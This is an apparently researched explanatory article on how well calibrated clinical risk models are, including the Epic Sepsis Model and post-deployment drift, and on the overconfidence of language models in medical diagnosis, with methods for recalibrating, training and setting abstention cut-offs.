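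*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine treatment. At a second center, its calibration slope was only 0.304, and about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. It still ranked patients very well, with an AUROC close to 0.90. The low slope could be due to overfitting or to a difference between the two groups of patients.

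Differences in measurement also cause errors. Laboratories use different test kits, and two people measuring blood flow in a tumor by ultrasound can get different results. If a model doubles a patient's odds of disease for each extra unit of a blood marker, and a new hospital's kit reads one unit too high, the model will estimate an 18% risk for a patient whose true risk is 10%. If the kit is right on average but less precise, the marker becomes weaker evidence than the model assumes, and the predictions become too extreme.

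Image classifiers can pick up differences between hospitals that have nothing to do with disease. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) cites a study by Zech and colleagues of a pneumonia classifier that had learned features specific to particular hospitals. Its performance varied widely between them. If most of the pneumonia images in the training data come from one hospital, a classifier can score well by recognizing that hospital's equipment, but this stops working on images from other hospitals.

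### Labels that record something else

Developers building a model need a label for each past patient showing whether they had the disease. If the label records something else, the model can be perfectly calibrated for that instead of for the disease. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software is used by more than half of US hospitals, released it in 2018.

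To build its sepsis model, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and took the time a doctor intervened as the start of the disease, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the model at Michigan, pointed out that doctors miss some cases of sepsis. Epic had therefore built a model to predict the cases doctors recognized, at the time they recognized them. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

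Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The team used a definition of sepsis closer to that of US health agencies, and did not count alerts that came after a doctor had intervened as successes.

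The model discriminated poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, with sepsis in 7% of stays. In 1,000 stays, the model would flag 23 of the 70 with sepsis and 158 of the 930 without it, so about one alert in eight would be correct.

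Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the team also found poor calibration. This is separate from the problem of false alarms, since a hospital that chose to send alerts at a 10% risk would get mostly false alarms even from a perfectly calibrated model. Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently.

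Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations were using it, while more than 100 still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It discriminated better than the original in all four.

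| | AUROC | Score (0–100) that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of patients reaching that score who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same score means different things at different hospitals, even after tuning. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Nor does a score of 37 mean a 37% chance of sepsis, since only 25% of the Emory patients who reached that score or higher had it. Part of that gap may arise because the method counts a patient as soon as any one of many scores reaches the cut-off. But Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the score is not meant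 to be an absolute probability.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without tuning in three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, using only the last eight hours before sepsis for those who developed it. It was 0.62 when they judged scores throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The lower figure is closer to a doctor's experience, because a doctor has to respond to each alert without knowing what will happen.

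### Drift after installation

Kopanitsa followed four systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after installation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time.

| | Slope before use | Slope after the first six months | AUROC before use | AUROC after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
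| Sepsis | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory results and records | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Calibration usually worsened before AUROC did. During the first six months, the sepsis model's calibration slope fell to 0.86 while its AUROC slipped only from 0.80 to 0.79, so a hospital monitoring only the AUROC would have seen little change. Its calibration intercept later reached −0.41, meaning that a prediction of 20% should typically have been about 14%. By contrast, the AUROC of the model that used scans had already dropped to 0.83 in the first six months.

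The decline had little to do with the patients' demographics. It was more closely associated with missing inputs, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that hadn't arrived when the model ran. This suggests that changes in how staff record and deliver data can worsen a model's performance even when the patients stay much the same, though the study can't prove it. Kopanitsa did not name the systems, so other hospitals can't check whether they use the same ones.

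Drift can also be simpler to correct. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive-care patients in Silesia, Poland, from 2010 to 2020. For 15 of the 37 risk factors, the link with death differed significantly between periods after adjustment for the other factors. When a model was tested on later patients, its calibration slope stayed near 1, partly because these changes offset one another, but its intercept shifted and it predicted too many deaths. A single correction to everyone's odds would fix most of that error, though it would not be enough for Kopanitsa's sepsis model.

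### Repairing the numbers

The smallest repair is to shift the intercept. If the findings are equally strong evidence of disease in both places, a hospital needs only a good estimate of its own prevalence. Otherwise it needs its own patients' outcomes to choose the shift that makes the average prediction match the share who were ill. With 100 cases of an uncommon disease, the corrected odds would still be uncertain by at least about 20% in either direction. A shift also can't correct the spread of the predictions.

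Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, corrects the spread as well:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original score

The hospital estimates *a* and *b* from patients whose outcomes it knows and whose data weren't used to train the model. For a risk model, the original score is usually its log-odds, so the method corrects the intercept and slope together. For an image classifier, the method can turn an arbitrary score into a probability. If a classifier's outputs are converted to log-odds and the best values are *a* = −2 and *b* = 0.5, an output of 0.99 becomes 57% and an output of 0.90 becomes 29%. Because the hospital estimates only two numbers, a few hundred patients can be enough, provided that at least 100 are ill and at least 100 are not. But the method assumes that one smooth curve of this shape fits all the scores.

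Isotonic regression drops that assumption and requires only that the probability never fall as the score rises. It sorts patients by score and merges neighboring groups whose illness rates are out of order. If five equal groups, from lowest score to highest, have illness rates of 2%, 6%, 4%, 20% and 50%, it merges the second and third and assigns both 5%. This can correct a curve of almost any upward shape, but it needs more data, often a thousand patients or more, because each step is estimated from only some of the patients. For example, if the ten patients with the highest scores all happen to be ill, the next patient who scores that high will be given a 100% probability of illness.

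None of these repairs can improve how the model ranks patients by risk. Platt scaling could have corrected the average and spread of the Innsbruck predictions, but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.69. Refitting can improve the ranking because it changes the weights of the inputs. But it needs the most data, including every input as well as the outcome, and with too few patients the model overfits again.

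Some hospitals could retrain their models often. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated this for a model that predicts which children will need admission. The expected calibration error was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. Frequent retraining is easier for admissions because they are common and the hospital knows the outcome quickly. A hospital seeing 20,000 emergency patients with chest pain a year would take about five years to collect 100 cases of torn aorta, and by then the earliest cases might no longer represent its patients.

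All of these repairs also depend on the labels. If a hospital recalibrates a sepsis model against billing codes, the model's scores will match how often the hospital bills for sepsis, which may differ from how often patients have it.

Monitoring can show when a model needs repair, but outcomes arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, they took 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for the outpatient diagnoses. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model against an earlier substitute, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Hospitals can also immediately see when inputs are missing or delayed, and track how often this happens. An increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities are now too high or too low.

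### When an alert changes the outcome

A model's calibration is harder to check once doctors act on its scores. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and gives each a 40% chance of deteriorating. Without treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of those cases, so only 20 patients deteriorate. The model's estimate was correct for untreated patients, but it now appears to be twice the true risk.

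Recalibrating would make things worse. The hospital would lower these patients' risk scores from 40% to 20%. If doctors act only on scores above 30%, they would stop treating these patients, and 40 in every 100 would then deteriorate.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model. The more often doctors acted on its alerts, and the better the treatment worked, the lower its AUROC appeared, although its predictions hadn't changed. One solution is to hide the output for randomly chosen patients, but this becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on it. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back:

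true share of alerts that were right = observed share + (cases prevented ÷ number of alerts)

In the example, this is 20/100 + 20/100, or 40%. The method worked in simulations, but it needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. If doctors treat sicker patients for reasons that aren't in the records, the estimate will be wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a different approach, in which models predict a patient's risk under a stated treatment. These models need similar assumptions unless the data come from a randomized trial.

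Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help produce the sepsis label that makes the alert count as correct. The four health systems recorded sepsis about as often after installing the new version as before, so this effect was probably small. But all four had previously used the original model's alerts, which could have influenced the earlier rates.

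Treatment could also explain some of the drift that Kopanitsa found. The deterioration model predicted transfer to intensive care, and ward teams reviewed the patients it rated high-risk, whose transfers prompt treatment could sometimes prevent. But the transfer rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, so unless patients were also getting sicker, the teams can't have prevented many transfers. More likely, the model's predictions rose, which fits the increase in missing inputs.

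## Why language models overstate their confidence in medical answers

A language model generates its confidence percentages as text, like the rest of its answer, and often nobody has fitted them to the outcomes of real patients. A risk model, by contrast, usually starts out calibrated, at least in the hospital where its developers built it.

### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask it for a diagnosis and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The percentage it writes is its stated confidence. This method takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, and the stated confidence is what a doctor using a chatbot would see.

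A program can also calculate confidence in the whole answer from the probabilities the model gave to each word or piece of a word. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. A model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a kind of drug poisoning, and wrote the name in five pieces: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". It gave "Ant" a low probability but the later pieces very high ones, because little else could follow. The average was 75%, far too high for a diagnosis that depended on one doubtful choice.

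Multiplying the probabilities avoids that problem. If the first piece has a probability of 15% and the other four have 95% each, the average is 79% but the product is 0.15 × 0.95⁴, or 12%. However, the product is the chance of writing that exact name, and a disease can have several names. A model that strongly favors one disease might split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", giving each a low figure. Many of these methods also need access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't usually provide.

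The remaining way to get a confidence score is sample agreement. A model chooses its words partly at random, so its answer can change from one run to the next. A program can ask the same question many times and count how often each diagnosis comes up. Suppose ten runs for a patient with chest pain give pulmonary embolism seven times, pneumonia twice and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) once. The confidence in pulmonary embolism is 0.7.

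That figure ignores how the other three answers are divided. Semantic entropy takes them into account. The program groups answers that mean the same thing, finds the share *p* of answers in each group, and computes

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

For the ten answers this is

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is measured in nats, and a higher value means more disagreement. If all ten answers agreed, it would be 0. If seven gave one diagnosis and the other three all gave pneumonia, it would be 0.61.

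Suppose the seven embolism answers read "pulmonary embolism" three times, "PE" twice and "a clot in the lung" twice. A program that didn't group answers by meaning would treat these as three different diagnoses, get an entropy of 1.56 and give its top answer a confidence of only 30%.

Researchers sometimes rescale entropy, which is not a probability, to run from 0 to 1. One version is 1 − entropy ÷ ln(*k*), where *k* is the number of possible answers. With five possible answers, the example gives 1 − 0.80 ÷ 1.61, or 0.50. The same ten answers produce a confidence of 70% by one method and 50% by the other, and neither figure depends on how often the model has been right. Ten runs are also too few for a precise estimate, because a model could plausibly answer "embolism" in seven of them if its long-run rate were anywhere from 35% to 93%.

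More runs would make the estimate more precise, but they can't reveal a consistent mistake. If a patient has an aortic dissection (a torn aorta) and the model answers "pulmonary embolism" all ten times, the agreement is 100% and the entropy is 0, so the wrong answer gets the highest possible confidence. Agreement shows only how strongly the model favors one answer over the others it might give. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia would all fit, but a model may answer "flu" almost every time because flu is so common in its training data. For the same reason, models are less likely to suggest rare diseases such as aortic dissection.

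### The models of 2024

Early tests found that models' stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 655 questions from medical licensing exams, each in three wordings. The models had to divide 100% among the four options.

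On average, the models stated a confidence of 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Llama-3-70B had the largest gap (59.5% when right and 53.6% when wrong), followed by GPT-4o (64.4% and 59.0%). A doctor couldn't use a difference of five or six points to decide which answers to check. One small model, Qwen2-7B, was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

Not all of the models were overconfident on average. GPT-4o got 74% of the questions right with an average confidence of 63%, while the older GPT-4 got 66% right with an average confidence of 84%. A hospital could correct an average that is too high or too low, but it can't pick out the errors using a confidence score that is nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

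### Ultrasound cases and medical images

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-4o for comparison, on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case included images, a few words about the patient and a choice of answers. The models answered every case 20 times and stated their confidence each time.

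In the table, "calibration error" means expected calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. The figures for stated confidence come from each model's first answer.

| | First answer correct | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, sample agreement | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
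| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, scoring well above the 57% average of the people who took the quizzes, mainly radiologists and trainees. Yet its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement among its sampled answers separated them much better, but using agreement made little difference for the other models. With only 94 cases, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. Han and colleagues note that earlier studies also suggested that agreement can be a better guide than stated confidence.

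The calibration error of stated confidence was 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for GPT-5, but most of this improvement could come from GPT-5 getting more answers right rather than judging its own answers better. Accuracy rose from 44% to 67%. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average stated confidence fell only from about 90% to about 85%. A model that always states 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy approaches 90%, and worse again on harder cases, where its accuracy falls.

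The three newer models in the study date from August to November 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. A stronger model would probably have a lower calibration error on these 94 cases. That alone wouldn't show that the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time on cases that are difficult for it, where a doctor most needs to know this.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that eight open models often repeated the same wrong answer. The models answered questions about radiology images, such as which organ is shown or whether anything is abnormal. Many of these questions are simpler than a diagnosis. The researchers measured confidence by how much 20 answers to the same question agreed.

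| | Correct | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 56% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 61% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 65% | 95% |
| InternVL3, 2 billion | 55% | 77% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 62% | 81% |
| InternVL3, 38 billion | 55% | 77% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 43% | 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion | 47% | 75% |

All eight models were overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points. The largest Qwen model was more accurate than the smallest, but its answers also agreed with each other more often, so both models were overconfident by about 30 points. Much of this agreement must have been on wrong answers.

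Byun and colleagues also tried different ways of asking models to state their confidence. Telling the model to reason step by step, or warning it of a penalty for confident errors, did not reliably help. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each worked better. On open-ended questions, it reduced the average calibration error of the mid-sized models from 0.42 to 0.36, which is still very large.

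### Better diagnoses without much better probabilities

A model can become much better at naming diseases without becoming equally good at estimating their probabilities. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview and GPT-4 five primary-care cases from an earlier study, in which 553 practitioners, mostly doctors, had estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had used published research to set a reference range for each answer. Each model answered each case 100 times.

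The table gives the median estimate after a positive test for the four conditions with detailed results.

| | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischemia | 2–11% | 11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The average error across all three stages and four conditions was 16 percentage points for o1-preview, 23 for GPT-4 and 31 for the practitioners. More than half of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 came from one estimate, the probability of ischemia after a positive stress test. The two models were close on most of the other estimates, and the published version of the study describes o1-preview as only modestly better overall.

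The difference in diagnosis was clearer. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6% of 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The newer model failed less than half as often.

Although o1-preview is good at diagnosis, in the urinary infection case it started with too high a probability and gave the test too much weight. Before the test, it put the probability of infection at 15%, when the reference range was 0–1%. After a positive result, it raised this to 90%. In odds, this is a rise from 0.18 to 9, so the model treated a positive result as about 51 times as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without. Moving from the top of the reference range before the test to the top of the range after it, from 1% to 8.3%, implies a ratio of only about 9. Even with that ratio, the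 model's initial estimate of 15% would have risen to about 61%.

To name a disease, a model has to recognize which conditions fit the findings, but to estimate the disease's probability, it also has to consider how common the disease is and how often the diagnostic test gives false positives. A model that gets better at diagnosis therefore may not improve as much at estimating probabilities. The five cases show that a model can diagnose accurately and still give inaccurate probabilities. They are too few to establish how large this gap usually is, and the reference ranges are expert estimates rather than counts of patients who turned out to be ill.

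It also gives a reason not to dismiss the models. The practitioners were further from the reference range on most questions, and badly wrong about breast cancer. Doctors would often have been closer to the right figure if they had used o1-preview's estimate instead of their own, though not for urinary infection after a positive test.

### Proposed causes

One proposed cause is that standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores an average of 0.2 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Developers who choose the version with the highest score will tend to choose one that guesses.

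If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, guessing would raise the average score only when the probability *p* of being right was above 75%, because the average gain from a guess would be *p* − 3 × (1 − *p*).

The argument is sound but limited. Vempala, one of the paper's authors, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and it doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in medical answers comes from such tests. It also does more to explain why a model answers instead of declining than why it puts a particular percentage beside the answer. If the test ignores stated confidence, a model could guess, write "20%" next to the guess and lose no points.

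Some guesses are also easy to detect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. Asking the same question several times would reveal that kind of guess, but not the repeated errors that Byun and colleagues found.

Training on human approval could account for more of the inflated percentages. Developers usually adjust a model so that it gives the kinds of answers people prefer. If people prefer answers that sound certain, this will make the model sound more certain without making it right more often. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) states that this training, together with training to follow instructions, raises accuracy while inflating confidence. The paper cites two 2024 studies for this claim but doesn't test it in its own experiment. A direct test would give the same model the same medical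 questions before and after this training.

Medical training may also affect calibration. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four small, older models on 1,179 questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, which was trained on biomedical material, had a calibration error of 0.44, compared with 0.33 and 0.28 for two general models. Du and colleagues suggest that training on medical examples may harm calibration. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest error, at 0.26. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either kind of training.

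A more specific explanation is that models answer without enough information about the patient. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. A badly calibrated system diagnoses appendicitis with 98% confidence, then changes the diagnosis to a urinary tract infection with 95% confidence when the patient mentions watery diarrhea. A better system asks about diarrhea first, and its confidence is only 60% after the reply. Its confidence in gastroenteritis reaches 90% once it learns that the patient's wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch.

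Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 on 583 cases drawn from artificial patient records, real conversations between doctors and patients, and exam questions. They revealed each case in six steps, from a single exchange or sentence to the whole case, and asked for a diagnosis at each step. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the models received more information. A calibrated model's confidence should therefore be much lower at the start of a consultation than at the end.

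GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with its accuracy. Across the six steps, the correlation between the two was at least 0.98 in all three sets of cases. The correlation between accuracy and the share of samples that agreed was 0.11 for the artificial patients, 0.36 for the conversations and 0.83 for the exam cases. Sample agreement was a poor guide to whether GPT-4.1 had enough information, although it was very useful for Gemini on ultrasound cases.

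A high correlation doesn't mean that the confidence was right, however. If accuracy rose steadily from 10% to 60% while confidence rose in step from 90% to 95%, the correlation would be 1, even though confidence started 80 points too high. The study measured correlation and AUROC but not calibration, so it doesn't show how much overconfidence the missing information causes. It does show that accuracy depends heavily on how much the model has been told, and that several common measures of confidence don't reliably track accuracy.

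The best method for separating right from wrong diagnoses also depended on the type of case. Stated confidence worked best for the artificial patients and the real conversations, but it did poorly on the exam cases, where sample agreement worked best. A hospital can't assume that a method chosen on exam questions will work in its consultations.

### Rescaling and combining the numbers

Platt scaling, the two-number correction that hospitals can use for risk models, also works on stated confidence. Byun and colleagues applied it to their mid-sized models, and the average calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with fixed answers and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open-ended ones. When they grouped the answers into bins of equal size instead of equal width, the remaining error was about 0.10. The improvement was still large, but smaller than it appeared with equal-width bins.

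The researchers fitted the correction on some of the questions and tested it on others from the same three collections, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on different material. If a model is right 65% of the time on the questions used for fitting but 40% of the time in a hospital, its corrected confidence scores will probably be too high in the hospital. Platt scaling also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it couldn't have helped separate Gemini's right ultrasound answers from its wrong ones.

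Combining two signals can change how models rank on calibration. Han and colleagues multiplied the share of samples giving an answer by the average confidence stated for it. If seven of ten samples give "embolism", with an average stated confidence of 90%, the combined score is 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. The combined score had a calibration error of 0.10 for GPT-5, 0.12 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 for GPT-4o.

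Part of that improvement is automatic, because the product can't be higher than either of the numbers multiplied, so it lowers the confidence of models that were overconfident. The gain in AUROC is better evidence that the method helps, but it was small. For GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.77 with the combined score and 0.74 with agreement alone. For Claude, the first stated confidence did slightly better than the combined score. Han and colleagues also devised and tested the score on the same 94 cases, and did not try it on any others. The score would not lower confidence in a consistent mistake, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times at 95% confidence gets a combined score of 95%.

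Sampling also takes time. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took about half an hour in total for each case. However, a hospital could do the runs at the same time, and about ten runs seemed to be enough.

Byun and colleagues added a signal that comes from the image. Their program takes ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered version that should have the same medical meaning. From these it computes a score for how likely it is that the answer isn't based on the image. A version of Platt scaling with two inputs then combines this score with the model's confidence:

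corrected log-odds = a × confidence + b × image score + d

The value of *b* was never positive, so a worse image score never raised the confidence. The method increased the AUROC by an average of 0.05, and by 0.10 for stated confidence on open-ended questions. The researchers also fitted the method on one collection and tested it on the others, and which collection they fitted it on made fairly little difference. This is stronger evidence than the ultrasound study's, but all three collections consist of similar questions about medical images, so a new collection is a much easier test than a new hospital with real patients.

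### Training a model to give better numbers

Another option is to train the model itself. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, did this with ConRad, a training method for models that write reports on chest X-rays. They used a small medical model, which wrote a report and then a confidence from 0 to 10. An automated judge compared the report with a reference report and gave it a quality score *s* between 0 and 1. With the confidence *c* rescaled to the same range, the model's reward was

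reward = 100 × [s × ln(c) + (1 − s) × ln(1 − c)]

This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the report's expected quality. The reports had an average quality of about 0.25. For a report of that quality, a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of −175, and 0.25 gives −56. Training adjusted only how the model chose the confidence number, so the quality of the reports didn't change.

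Confidence scores became lower, and the calibration error fell from 0.64 to 0.11. A model that gave every report a confidence score of 0.25 would also have a low calibration error, so the correlation between confidence and quality is a more useful result. It rose from 0.14 to 0.43, which means the scores also became more informative.

In a second experiment, the model rated its confidence in each sentence out of 10. Before training, it gave a 10 to 1,379 sentences, and the reference reports supported about 45% of what those sentences stated. After training, it gave a 10 to only 53 of 6,317 sentences, with about 64% support. Even then, a doctor who took a 10 to mean certainty would often be wrong.

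Without further training, ConRad cut calibration error from 0.31 to 0.03 on IU-Xray, a collection of chest X-rays separate from its training data. This is the strongest result for any of these repairs, although the test again used chest X-rays and the same kind of automated judge scored the reports.

Radiologists' opinions gave weaker support. Three of them rated 50 reports sentence by sentence. The trained model's confidence correlated at 0.27 with their average rating and at 0.10 with whether they accepted every sentence in the report. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe the scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgment, but correlations this low are weak evidence of that. Because the confidence score estimates a report's quality, a doctor couldn't compare it with a threshold for treating a particular disease.

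Tang and Chen trained a model to give a probability for every answer on a supplied list, which is closer to what a differential diagnosis needs. Its calibration error was up to ten times lower than that of a version of the same model trained to write its answers as text. The test images were new to the model but came from the same collections as the training images. The list version also received more detailed training, which could explain some of the improvement. Its probabilities for competing diagnoses always add up to 100%, so it can't assign any probability to a disease that isn't on the list.

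Ren and colleagues designed MedConf to check whether the patient has said enough to support a diagnosis, which none of these methods does. It looks up the typical symptoms of the suggested disease and marks each one as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said. The model then bases its confidence on that comparison. For the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gives appendicitis 30% because several important signs are still missing. With Llama-3.1 and the artificial patients, MedConf's AUROC was 0.13 higher than the average of the 27 methods they compared it with. MedConf did well on all three sets of cases, but the researchers again measured correlation and AUROC, so their results don't show whether diagnoses given 30% are right about 30% of the time.

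## Letting the system abstain or hand a case to a doctor

A hospital can set a confidence cut-off for a diagnostic system, use the system's answers at or above it, and send the other cases to a doctor. This is called selective answering, and each unanswered case is an abstention. The confidence score then only has to separate the answers that are safe to use unchecked from the rest, which is simpler than estimating the probability of every disease on a list.

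### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. The error among answered cases is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system diagnoses 100 patients. It gives 40 answers a confidence of 95%, and 38 are right. Another 30 answers get a confidence of 80%, and 24 are right. The last 30 get 57%, and only 13 are right.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error among answered cases | Cases sent to a doctor | Sent to a doctor although the system was right |
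|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 8 | 11% | 30 | 13 |
| 90% | 40% | 2 | 5% | 60 | 37 |

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% removes 23 of the 25 errors, but a doctor then has to look at 60 patients, including 37 the system had diagnosed correctly.

The best cut-off depends on the losses from errors and reviews. Suppose an unnoticed error counts as a loss of ten units and a doctor's review as a loss of one. If the doctor is always right, the system should answer when (1 − *p*) × 10 is less than 1, where *p* is its chance of being right, so the cut-off is 90%. If the doctor would get 10% of these cases wrong, the expected loss from a review rises to 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units, and the cut-off falls to 80%.

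A second system could give the same confidences and also get 75 patients right, but make its errors in different groups. It is right for 34 of the 40 patients at 95% confidence, 24 of the 30 at 80% and 17 of the 30 at 57%. Both systems have an expected calibration error of 0.04. The first is too confident by 14 percentage points in its least confident group, and the second by 10 points in its most confident group. If the systems answer only when their confidence is at least 90%, the first is wrong in 5% of its answers and the second in 15%.

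The first system's miscalibration does no harm at that cut-off because a doctor sees all of those cases, but no doctor reviews the second system's confident errors. An average over all cases can't show this difference.

### Finding a cut-off that holds

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, looked for safe confidence cut-offs for five general-purpose open models that answer questions about medical images. They compared nine methods of scoring confidence on three collections of questions: SLAKE (radiology), PATH-VQA (pathology) and GMAI-MMBench (a broad mix). Four of the methods use a probe, a small program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The researchers first trained the probes on questions about everyday photographs.

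They tested up to 100 possible cut-offs on questions with known answers. For each cut-off, they calculated an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers. Of the cut-offs whose limit was within a chosen tolerance, they kept the one that accepted the most answers. The method allows at most a 5% chance that the true error rate exceeds the tolerance.

The upper limit matters because a small sample can make a cut-off look better than it is. If 8 of 40 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as a third. When the researchers chose the cut-off that accepted the most answers with an observed error of 20% or less, the error on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 tests. When they used the upper limit instead, the error exceeded 20% in 1 of 210 tests.

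Cut-offs strict enough to limit errors rejected most of the models' answers. With a tolerance of 20%, or one wrong answer in five, the best method could accept only 11.5% of the answers to SLAKE questions across the five models, and none of the answers to PATH-VQA. Local data raised the share of answers one probe could accept from 6.8% to 37.6%, when the researchers retrained it on half of 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and used the other half to set the cut-off. In the main tests, no method could guarantee an error rate below 10% for the five models together, or one of 5% for any single model.

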